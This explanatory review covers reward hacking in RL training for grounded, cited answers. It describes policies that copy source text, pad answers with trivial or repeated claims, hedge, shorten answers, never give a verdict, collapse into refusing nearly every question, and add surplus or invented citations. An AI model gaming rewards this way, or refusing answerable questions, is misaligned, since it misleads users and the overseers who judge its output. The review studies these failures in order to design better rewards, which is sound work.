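Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, so copying was the easiest way to satisfy them. These instructions don't explain why labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A baseline that just reproduced the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model in 60% of news comparisons and 55% of Reddit comparisons.

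Replacing the automatic checker with people would therefore not remove the incentive to copy, particularly if they work quickly and their instructions don't mention copying. Whether copying counts as gaming depends on what the summaries were for. They were far more accurate than GPT-2's earlier text, but the researchers concluded that the labellers had rewarded something different from the quality the researchers had intended.

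### A real gain with little copying

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used an entailment model as the reward. The main test was on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. According to earlier research the paper cites, only about a fifth of these reference summaries follow from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. The team took an 11-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate the summaries and trained it further to raise the entailment model's score, while a KL term kept it near its starting point. They expected that the policy might resort to copying the article, and they measured how much it copied.

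| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries the entailment model accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Summaries people judged fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Summaries people judged to cover the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Summaries people judged concise | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Summary words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Copy density | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Words per summary | 21.7 | 17.7 |

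Copy density is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied runs, divided by the length of the summary. A summary made up of one copied 18-word sentence would have a density of 18. A density of 0.98 means the copied runs were very short, so the policy achieved almost all of its improvement without copying sentences from the article.

Human raters confirmed the improvement. The score from human raters rose by 29 points, nearly as much as the entailment model's rise of 31. But the entailment model greatly overstated how reliable the summaries had become. It classified 36% of summaries as unsupported before training and 5% after, a reduction of 85%. Human raters judged 73% unsupported before training and 43% after, a reduction of 40%.

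Part of this discrepancy comes from the strictness of the human test. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries, with instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and all three agreed on support in only 60% of cases. The discrepancy was also large before training began, but training did not reward the policy for fixing errors the entailment model missed. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Additions like this made up most of the remaining errors, and the entailment model accepted most of them.

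In a version with a stronger KL term, Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries for which the entailment verdict had changed during training. In 27, the policy had left out a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Both changes lowered the risk of error because the summaries claimed less. Raters found that the large model still kept the important points, but a model with 220 million parameters ended up writing summaries half as long as the references.

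The starting model probably explains why this policy copied so little. That model had learned to condense a whole article into one sentence, which few of the article's own sentences can do, and the KL term kept the policy close to that model. The results from Ziegler and colleagues fit this explanation, since whole-sentence copying for news fell from 98% to 30% when the model was trained on written summaries first. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces sometimes. Qwen3.5-9B took 39% of its words from the passages before training began, so GRPO had plenty of copied answers to reinforce.

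### When readers want a quotation

Copying may, however, be what the reader needs. Someone checking a medical or legal answer may trust the source's exact words more than a model's paraphrase. GopherCite serves this need by quoting its sources word for word. According to Menick and colleagues, readers can judge whether a source supports an answer faster from a specific quotation than from a link to a whole page.

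In that design, the quotation accompanies an answer in the model's own words, and raters saw the two in separate boxes. The copied sentences in the GRPO experiment were not labeled as quotations, so a reader would have taken them for the model's own explanation.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the answer itself should be mostly copied text. They reason that copying avoids paraphrasing errors and that the copied words serve as their own evidence. They start from the observation that, among six models in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, those that copied more had fewer unsupported words.

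They then prompted models to write high-copying answers by reordering extracted sentences, joining them with short transitions, or revising a draft repeatedly until it copied enough. DPO on answers to only 365 questions trained smaller models to write this way. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows passages that contradict common knowledge, the trained models beat the best alternative by 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points, with Llama-3-8B reaching 92.8%.

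These results show that a model can learn to rely on its passages from very little data. They are weaker evidence that copied answers serve readers better. FaithEval scores multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't measure how useful a written explanation is. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, although the team tested on FaithEval's other 759 questions. The training also taught more than copying, because the best high-copying answer ended with the correct conclusion and others ended with wrong ones.

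Strict extraction also made the text less fluent. With Mistral-7B, reordered sentences had an average perplexity of 47, compared with 27 for ordinary answers. Lower perplexity, as measured by a language model, indicates more natural text. Repeated revision reduced it to 21, so an answer can copy heavily and still be fluent. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may reproduce its sources' biases and errors word for word.

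The negative correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness in the audit by Liu and colleagues is based on the averages of only four systems, so it seems to be weak evidence against copying. The researchers also used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping word sequences, to measure how closely supported statements matched their sources.

| System | Citation precision | Similarity to source (BLEU) | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
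|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Systems that stayed closer to their sources had higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying raises precision but makes answers less useful when the copied text doesn't answer the question. For example, Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, and it instead copied accurate statements about biological evolution.

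Four averages aren't enough to establish this explanation. The systems also used different models and search methods, and their usefulness ratings were all within 0.3 points of each other. Much of the pattern comes from Bing Chat. Among the other three, YouChat was closer to its sources than Perplexity and still had a higher usefulness rating. The Bing Chat example also has a relevance problem that a well-chosen quotation wouldn't have.

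*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) separates the wording from the choice of sources much better than the audit does. GPT-4 answered questions mostly in quotations, then rewrote the same answers as a paraphrase, as a shorter version with no new claims, and as a free version that could add information. People judged these alongside plain search extracts and other systems. Moving from extracts towards free writing raised perceived usefulness by up to 200%, but it also cut the share of properly cited sentences by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. These are the largest differences across four kinds of question, and the free version could add uncited claims by design.

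Readers therefore benefit from both styles. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people, and those who had used both search engines and chatbots without citations preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for research-heavy questions with less at stake. A reward for support doesn't depend on which kind of question the user asked, so it favours copying in both cases.

Pham and colleagues accept that an application may want verbatim quotation and say that ordinary support rewards already provide it, but their results suggest that even a user who wanted quotations would need more than these rewards produce. Plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that left out nearly three quarters of the expected information.

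## Vague, trivial and missing claims

The 14-word answers from plain GRPO scored close to the maximum because the reward was the share of supported statements. That share doesn't depend on how much an answer tells the reader, so a policy can raise it without finding support for anything new. If an answer makes ten claims and the passages support six, dropping the other four raises the share from 60% to 100%.

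| Version of the answer | Supported claims | All claims | Share | Supported claims that inform the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Four unsupported claims deleted | 6 | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Ten trivially true claims added | 16 | 20 | 80% | 6 |
| Only the safest claim kept | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Deleting the four unsupported claims does help the reader. Adding ten trivial ones leaves all four in place and makes them harder to find.

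When an answer is scored by the share of its claims that have support, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of support is higher than the current share. If S of the answer's T claims have support and the new claim has probability p of support, the expected share becomes (S + p) ÷ (T + 1), which is higher than S ÷ T only if p is greater than S ÷ T. For example, a claim with a 70% chance of support raises the expected score of an answer at 60% but lowers that of an answer at 90%.

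The standard therefore rises as the answer improves. If three claims have chances of 99%, 90% and 80%, their average is 89.7%. Dropping the riskiest raises the average to 94.5%, and dropping the next raises it to 99%. A policy that maximised the expected share would keep only its safest claim, however useful the others were.

Under the summed reward, the threshold is fixed at even odds. A sentence with one citation gains or loses 0.4, so adding one raises the expected reward whenever it is more likely than not to be supported. Ignoring the correctness reward, the original ten claims would score 0.8, the six supported ones 2.4, and the padded answer 4.8.

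### Trivial and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much padding can inflate factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a reference source confirms. One widely used version, FActScore, splits a biography into short sub-claims and checks each against Wikipedia rather than a set of cited passages, but the score is still the share of claims that are confirmed.

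Researchers identified two tricks a model can use. It can state things true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists and can breathe, or it can repeat and paraphrase the fact it is most likely to have right. One sample biography spends twenty sentences saying that an actress is Indian. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2 on text of each kind, so that the models produced such text when given an ordinary request for a biography.

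| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 contains little information about most of these people, yet its trivial biographies easily outscored Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because it requires at least one true fact to repeat.

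Padding can also hide errors. In another test, the team took the confirmed facts from ordinary biographies, falsified about half of them and appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With fewer than ten added sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Jiang and colleagues taught their models these tricks directly, so their results show only that the score is vulnerable to them. Other experiments suggest that reward training can lead to similar behaviour. In the copy-penalty run by Pham and colleagues, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that a reward of +1 for each reasoning sentence faithful to the source and −1 for any other led models to write correct sentences that added no information. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that general statements barely relevant to the question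 inflated both precision and the number of correct facts.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that last method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. This is weaker evidence that the reward caused the padding, because they trained for a tenth of the published number of steps and the reward hardly changed. They also compared the method with four others. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers, so the usual scores give considerable credit for irrelevant claims.

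### How Core selects claims

Core runs between the splitting and checking steps and passes on only distinct, informative sub-claims. An entailment model first tests whether each sub-claim follows from its source sentence, since splitting can introduce errors. It then compares the sub-claims in pairs. If one entails another, Core keeps at most one of them, so twenty paraphrases of a fact count once.

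Core decides which sub-claims to keep by giving each a weight based on how surprising it is. The user supplies a list of "bleached" claims that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X is famous". A second model estimates the probability P of the sub-claim given each bleached claim, and the weight is the smallest value of −log P. Core subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of the emptiest sub-claims negative. It then keeps the permitted set with the highest total weight, which leaves those sub-claims out.

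For the question about the Harwick bridge, the bleached claims might include "The bridge closed". The sub-claim that the bridge has closed then has a probability of 1 and a weight of 0, so Core would drop it. If the sub-claim that two steel supports have cracks has a probability of 2%, its weight is about 3.9 using natural logarithms, and Core would check it.

The weights also discourage listing every possible answer. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting that claim in two produces one true claim and one false one. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false, and give the text no credit.

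In the table, Core removes most of the advantage of trivial and repetitive biographies and lowers the score of ordinary ones by about four points. It lowered the score of ordinary medical answers more, from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may contain many easy claims, or Core may have discarded some useful ones. Jiang and colleagues tested Core only as a way of scoring text and did not train a policy against it.

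Core also doesn't remove the incentive to delete unsupported claims, because its score is still the share of claims that are supported. In the ten-claim example, it would discard the trivial additions and return the score to 60%, but deleting the four unsupported claims would still raise the score to 100%.

### Vague and hedged wording

A claim can become safer without disappearing. If one statement follows from another, any passage that supports the stronger one also supports the weaker one. Passage A supports each of these sentences:

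- Engineers closed the bridge after finding cracks in two steel supports.
- Engineers closed the bridge after finding damage.
- An inspection may have played some part in the closure.

When a model makes a claim vaguer, the new version is at least as likely to have support as the old one, but it tells the reader less. Roit and colleagues saw this in a trained summarizer, which sometimes replaced a specific place with a broader description. Core would give the vaguest version of a claim a low weight, but a plain support score weights all versions equally.

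*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for answers based on long documents, deals with vagueness by first disqualifying responses that don't properly address the request. In one example, a user asked for the main causes of a fall in revenue, and the response said only that the company had faced challenges in the third quarter. The document fully supported this response, but the response received no credit because it named no cause.

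A hedge is accurate when the source is equally uncertain, as with the council's plan to reopen the bridge. But describing the documented cracks as "possible structural concerns" adds doubt that the source doesn't contain.

### Shorter answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of content in two trained models. Their reward for long answers was 1 if a language-model judge found support for every claim, and 0 otherwise. A penalty of up to 0.2 discouraged answers with little information.

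This all-or-nothing rule strongly favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims gets full credit 49% of the time, while an answer with six gets it 74% of the time. That difference of 0.25 is larger than the entire penalty for low information.

The next table shows results on documents from FACTS Grounding. The last two columns come from multiplying the reported number of claims by the reported accuracy.

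| Model | Claims per answer | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 14.2 | 85.2% | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 6.2 | 95.4% | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 8.5 | 83.6% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 4.5 | 92.6% | 4.2 | 0.3 |

MiMo's answers lost about 86% of their unsupported claims, but also half of their supported ones. The policy was therefore selective about what it left out, though these figures don't show whether readers needed the supported claims it dropped. The judge that assigned the training rewards also produced these scores. With a different judge that could search the web, both models again wrote fewer claims and got more of them right.

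### Answers that never commit

A policy can also write at length while omitting the one statement the user asked for. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward didn't depend on whether a citation supported anything, the cited case existed or the answer was right. The experiment therefore tested a reward for looking well sourced and can't show what training against a support checker would have done.

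The test consisted of 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses containing the answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when the line was present | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
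| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Missing answer lines account for the whole fall in accuracy. Only 10.9% of responses gave an answer, and 65.7% of those were correct, so overall accuracy was 7.2%. The higher accuracy among responses that gave an answer is based on only about 35 responses, too few to establish that the model's legal reasoning had not deteriorated.

In one example, the untrained model answered a question about a contract clause correctly in two words. The trained model wrote 203 words explaining the clause and never gave a verdict.

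Truncation may explain this more simply than the "strategic abstention" in the paper's title. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, but the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish truncation from a learned preference against committing, and that a test with a higher limit would settle it. They also trained the model only once.

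Never committing to a verdict is provably an optimal response to a reward that ignores the verdict and favors length, because even occasional short, direct answers lower the average score. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, against an average of about 1.0 late in training. A correctness bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 to make the short answer competitive. It would be easier to ask for the verdict first and cap the length reward below the generation limit.

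### What a refusal earns

A refusal makes no claim that could be wrong, so its value depends on how the scoring rule treats it. The table compares four rules. The row for KnowRL, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced, covers only the correctness part of its reward.

| Rule | Credit for refusing | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions only | Question ignored | The model's current average |
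| Wang and colleagues, short questions: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.1 | 10% |
| KnowRL: 2 if right, −1 if wrong | 1 | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues, test score for long answers: 1 if every claim is right | 1 | Never |

Scoring a model only on the questions it attempts can make a weak model look reliable. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested fifteen models on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, the second-lowest result, and left 67.6% unanswered. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 49.6%, the seventh highest.

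Amatya and colleagues found the same effect in KnowRL's published model. The model declined most questions in a factual test, and its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% partly because the score excluded refusals. When they retrained a model using KnowRL's method with the published learning rate, or skipped the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, the model collapsed into refusing.

### When refusing is right

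Refusing is better than inventing an answer when the sources don't contain one. Pham and colleagues found that their judge preferred a refusal in such cases. A reward that never credits refusals teaches the policy to guess, so the difficulty is deciding how much credit to give them.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions requiring several facts by searching Wikipedia several times. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal a fixed reward of only 0.05. Under these rewards, an agent trained without first imitating successful searches refused 99.9% of questions.

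GRPO's scaling helps explain how a small reward for refusing can have a large effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of the reward. In a group of 16 attempts with 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether refusing earns 0.05 or 0.9. An agent that can't yet search well probably produces many such groups. Once every attempt is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and nothing pushes the policy back towards answering.

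Zhang and colleagues instead vary the credit by question. They first estimate p, the proportion of attempts an earlier version of the agent gets right, with a minimum of 5%. The basic reward for refusing is then

refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. With the best setting, γ = 0.2, refusing a question with a 5% success rate earns 0.45, while attempting it earns 0.05 on average. At a 50% success rate, refusing earns 0.13 and attempting earns 0.50. The two are equal at about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the refusal reward when the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

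The following results are for agents that first imitated successful searches. They are averages over three sets of questions, expressed per 1,000 questions.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Adjusted to each question, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |

Compared with no reward, the adjusted reward produced 180 more refusals, 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. The fixed reward prevented about as many wrong answers but produced 64 fewer right ones.

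### Justified and evasive refusals

One way to judge a trained policy is to use these counts to see what its refusals replaced. Most of the search agent's refusals replaced errors. With the copy penalty, however, refusals rose while the share of expected answers fell steeply. The starting model rarely declined when given the same passages, so many of the new refusals must have been on questions it could at least partly answer.

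A single refusal can be judged by checking whether the available passages contain the answer. The Harwick passages give the cost of the repairs but not who will pay, so "The repairs will cost £4 million, but the passages don't identify who is paying" is a justified refusal that still includes the relevant information. Declining to explain why the bridge closed would be evasive, because passage A gives the reason. A refusal that identifies the missing fact and cites what the search found is much easier to check than a general statement that there isn't enough information.

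Zhang and colleagues describe a refusal they consider well justified. The agent was asked how many miles of highway there were in the city where the Yongle Emperor, a fifteenth-century Chinese ruler, had greeted a certain visitor. It identified the visitor as a Tibetan lama and the city as Nanjing, and found a sentence about the city's highways, but declined to answer because the mileage was missing from the stored text. A more persistent agent might still have estimated it, because the same sentence gave the length of highway per hundred square kilometres and another search could have found the city's area.

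The training reward doesn't make this distinction, because it depends on how often an earlier agent succeeded and not on whether the search has found the answer this time. An agent can therefore earn credit for claiming it lacks information when the passages were adequate but the reasoning was difficult. Zhang and colleagues also warn that it may refuse more often on subjects that language models handle poorly, including minority cultures and languages with little training data. One way to detect unjustified refusals is to ask the same question with and without the passage that contains the answer, because an agent that refuses for lack of evidence should answer once it has the passage.

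## Surplus, irrelevant and invented citations

A policy can also leave its sentences as they are and change only the citations. It can cite extra passages that repeat what one passage already establishes, cite real sources unrelated to the statement, or make up sources. Which of these raises the reward depends on how the reward is calculated. A support checker evaluates the cited text, but some rewards depend only on the number of citations or whether the cited sources exist, and people comparing two answers may never open the links.

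### Why extra passages rarely lower recall

Both the summed and the averaged reward join a statement's cited passages before checking whether they support it. If one passage contains enough evidence, the joined text does too. Adding the ferry passage to the citations for a supported sentence about the bridge's closure therefore leaves recall unchanged. An extra passage can lower recall only if it contradicts the first one or makes the text so long that the checker misses the relevant words.

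Citing extra passages can also raise recall when a policy can't identify which passage supports a statement. If each of three passages independently has a 40% chance of supporting it, citing one gives a 40% chance of credit, while citing all three gives 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The reader then has to search three passages instead of one.

Under the averaged reward, this insurance costs nothing, because Shao and colleagues don't penalise surplus citations.

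The summed reward penalizes surplus citations because its precision test removes citations one at a time. If the sentence about the cracks cites passages A, B and C but only A supports it, the sentence earns 0.2 for being supported and 0.2 for citing A. It then loses 0.4 for citing B and C, so it scores 0. Citing only A would have earned 0.4.

That charge doesn't always deter a policy that is unsure of its source. Suppose one passage supports a sentence with probability p and a second does so independently with probability q, and they never support it only in combination. Citing the first alone earns 0.8p − 0.4 on average. Citing both earns 0.6 if each supports the sentence, 0.2 if only one does and −0.6 if neither does, which averages 0.8p + 0.8q − 0.4pq − 0.6. The second citation therefore pays when

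q > 1 ÷ (4 − 2p)

If the policy is certain that the first passage supports the sentence, a second is worth citing only if its chance of supporting the sentence is above 50%. If the first passage has a 50% chance, a one-in-three chance is enough for the second. The test discourages indiscriminate citing, but it tolerates hedging most when the policy is least certain of its statement's source.

The test does not catch repeated sources, because every passage that supports a sentence on its own earns 0.2. Three copies of the same council press release would earn the sentence 0.8, twice as much as one copy. Additional sources can be valuable, since two independent inspections are better evidence of cracks than one. But an entailment model compares each passage with the sentence separately, so it cannot detect whether two passages share an origin.

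### Paying for number and spread

Zhu and colleagues made the number and position of citations part of the reward for DeepRubric, their deep research model. In place of the simple share of valid identifiers, their format term is

format term = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of cited identifiers that exist, and m is the share of cited fragments long enough to be meaningful. The count score, n, is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, capped at 1. The spread score, d, depends on how much of the report lies between the first and last citation (40%), how evenly spaced the citations are (40%), and how close their average position is to the middle (20%). As in DR Tulu, the format term makes up 40% of the citation reward.

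When v and m are both 1, each new source up to the sixth adds 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 6, or about 0.013, to the citation reward. In a report with thirty claims, finding full support for a previously unsupported claim adds 0.6 ÷ 30, or 0.02. Adding a source therefore earns two thirds as much as supporting a claim, and it takes much less work. The policy can add any retrieved snippet to a claim that already has a good citation, because the judge reads the snippets together. Perfect spread can add up to 0.04, as much as supporting two more claims.

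The count bonus stops at six sources, which limits the incentive to add surplus citations. DR Tulu's reports on scientific literature average about 36 citations, although some probably point to the same source. If most reports in a training group already cite at least six sources, they all receive the same bonus and GRPO cancels it. The bonus then mainly discourages reports from citing fewer than six sources.

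A minimum still works badly for some questions. The Harwick search returned three passages, so an answer could earn only half the count bonus unless the policy searched for sources it didn't need. The spread score also favours a report with citations throughout over one that sets out its evidence first and then reasons from it.

The citation reward has a weight of 0.2, so each additional source adds less than 0.003 to the total reward. A separate format reward adds 0.04 if the report contains any inline citation. The incentive to include at least one citation is therefore about fifteen times as strong as the incentive to cite one more source.

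### Penalising repeated citations

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained InternReviewer, an agent that writes peer reviews of computer science papers, together with a second agent that writes the authors' replies. Both agents search an index of about 593,000 papers and end their answers with a reference list. The reward penalises an answer with more than 3.5 inline citations per listed source, and typically restricts the list to between two and five sources. A review with five sources can therefore contain up to 17 inline citations without penalty.

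Both limits are necessary because a policy under only the ratio could add more inline citations by lengthening the list, and one under only the cap on sources could repeat the same few after every sentence. Further deductions apply to duplicate entries (0.6) and out-of-order reference numbers (0.3).

The program also looks up every listed reference in the log of the agent's searches. If even one reference's title and identifier don't match a paper the agent retrieved, the whole answer loses a point. On held-out papers, the average score for this test rose from −0.82 for the untrained model to 0.86 for InternReviewer. Assuming a fully traceable list earns +1, these averages imply that the share of reviews with no untraceable references rose from about 9% to 93%.

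These results show that the agent learned to list papers it had found, but not that the papers support the review. The citation reward never compares a criticism with the paper cited for it, so a review could cite any retrieved paper for any criticism and still receive full credit. A separate part of the reward measures how closely the text resembles a human review, but it excludes the reference list.

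### How much over-citation training has produced

Su and colleagues describe their limit as a way to prevent "evidence inflation", not as a response to a measured problem. In models trained with a support checker, citation precision has risen whether the reward discouraged extra citations, encouraged them or did neither. The figures for the two deep research models come from a comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

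| Training | Rule on the number of citations | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ASQA | Deducts 0.2 for each unhelpful citation | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| Shao and colleagues, scientific literature, after 1,000 steps | None | 65.3% | 90.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, scientific literature | Pays for up to six distinct sources | 83.9% | 91.5% |

These policies therefore probably did not fill their answers with irrelevant passages. One reason may be that an extra citation does not increase the reward once a claim has full support and the report has enough sources, so training does not reinforce adding more.

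Redundant citations are harder to rule out, because citing several passages that each support a claim doesn't lower precision. They made up about a third of the citation errors that Huang and colleagues found in their final model, but without a matching sample from before training, it's unclear whether training made them more or less common.

The clearest increase in citations comes from a reward that counts them regardless of their content. In the legal experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, citations per response rose tenfold but still averaged less than one. Designers have mostly anticipated over-citation driven by a support checker rather than observed it.

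### What users vote for

If people prefer answers with more citations but don't read them, a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a public website. Users asked anything they liked, received answers from two anonymous systems with web search, and chose the answer they preferred. The team analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one answer's chance of beating another from the strength of the two systems and measurable differences between the answers. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.21).

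For about 800 conversations, the team also had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. With either coefficient, a one-unit advantage on the team's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched one to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

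A reward model trained on such votes would give nearly as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. Irrelevant citations are easier to produce, so training a policy on that reward would do little to steer it toward supporting ones.

The votes don't establish that irrelevant citations themselves persuade people. Users also preferred longer answers, which usually contain more claims and so more citations of every kind. Systems that retrieved more web pages may have cited more while also giving better answers. For some citations in the irrelevant group, the page covered a related subject or the claim went only slightly beyond the source, so a user could reasonably have found them helpful. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and call for controlled experiments.

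### Why researchers may prefer fewer

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern among researchers. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between answers to scientific questions, and 169 comparisons from a smaller collection, ResearchQA. Annotators in both had access to the cited sources.

The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity. Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the sources:

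diversity = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that point to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four sources twice each. An answer that cites one source eight times has a diversity of 0.

The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when its advantage on one measure grows by one standard deviation. The estimates hold constant the other measure, the answer's length and its amount of unique content. The last four rows show results for language models that judged the same SciArena answers without access to the sources.

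| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, SciArena | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Researchers, ResearchQA | +11.7 | −6.5 |
| Llama3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | +5.2 | No significant effect |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | No significant effect |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

Much of the conflict with Search Arena may come from what the two studies counted. When diversity is constant, a higher count mostly means citing the same sources again, and researchers may dislike seeing the same reference after every sentence. Miroyan and colleagues describe their overall count as the number of cited sources, which is closer to diversity, and both groups preferred more of that. But this difference can't explain the result for irrelevant citations, because that analysis counted each pairing of a claim with a citation.

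Extra citations could reflect a better search in Search Arena, where each system ran its own, but not in SciArena, where both models received the same retrieved papers. Controlling for unique content also removes some of the credit that citations might otherwise get for the information they accompany.

The readers probably matter too. Researchers judging answers in their field can more easily spot an irrelevant paper, whereas members of the public asking about products or the news may take the number of links as a sign of effort. Neither study tests this directly, but an experiment could show both groups the same answer with different numbers of relevant, irrelevant and repeated citations.

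The ResearchQA figures are weaker evidence than their size suggests. All 169 comparisons are between the same two models, so if one model cites more diverse sources and also writes better answers, the analysis can't fully separate source diversity from answer quality. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are also correlations.

Replacing human judges with a language model that can't open the sources wouldn't necessarily reward stuffing, since two of the four model judges penalised it. But all four preferred more diverse reference lists in SciArena, and a policy can diversify its list by adding papers it hasn't used. Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Scrambled titles or wrong years reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles reduced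 it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points.

Neither the number nor the diversity of citations measures whether they appear where readers want them. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should have a citation. People most often chose medical statements, which they preferred to vaguely worded ones 76% of the time. They chose sentences containing numbers in 61.9% of cases, while Mistral Small chose them in only 48.0%. The best of eleven models agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each pair had only one human judge, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed. Still, these preferences are a reason to doubt rewards for evenly spaced citations, because the sentences that need sources are rarely evenly spaced.

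### When models are asked for sources

A model without a search tool must recall its references from memory. An evaluator who counts references without looking them up will give an invented one as much credit as a real one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models behave as though training had taught them to exploit this. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before querying any model.

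The test used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for sources that don't exist. Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), four from each of three open models. The four were the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the version after preference optimization, and the final release.

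Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. A program looked up the 40,840 citations in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search examined the ones the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation. Naboulsi later repeated the analysis with three more checkpoints.

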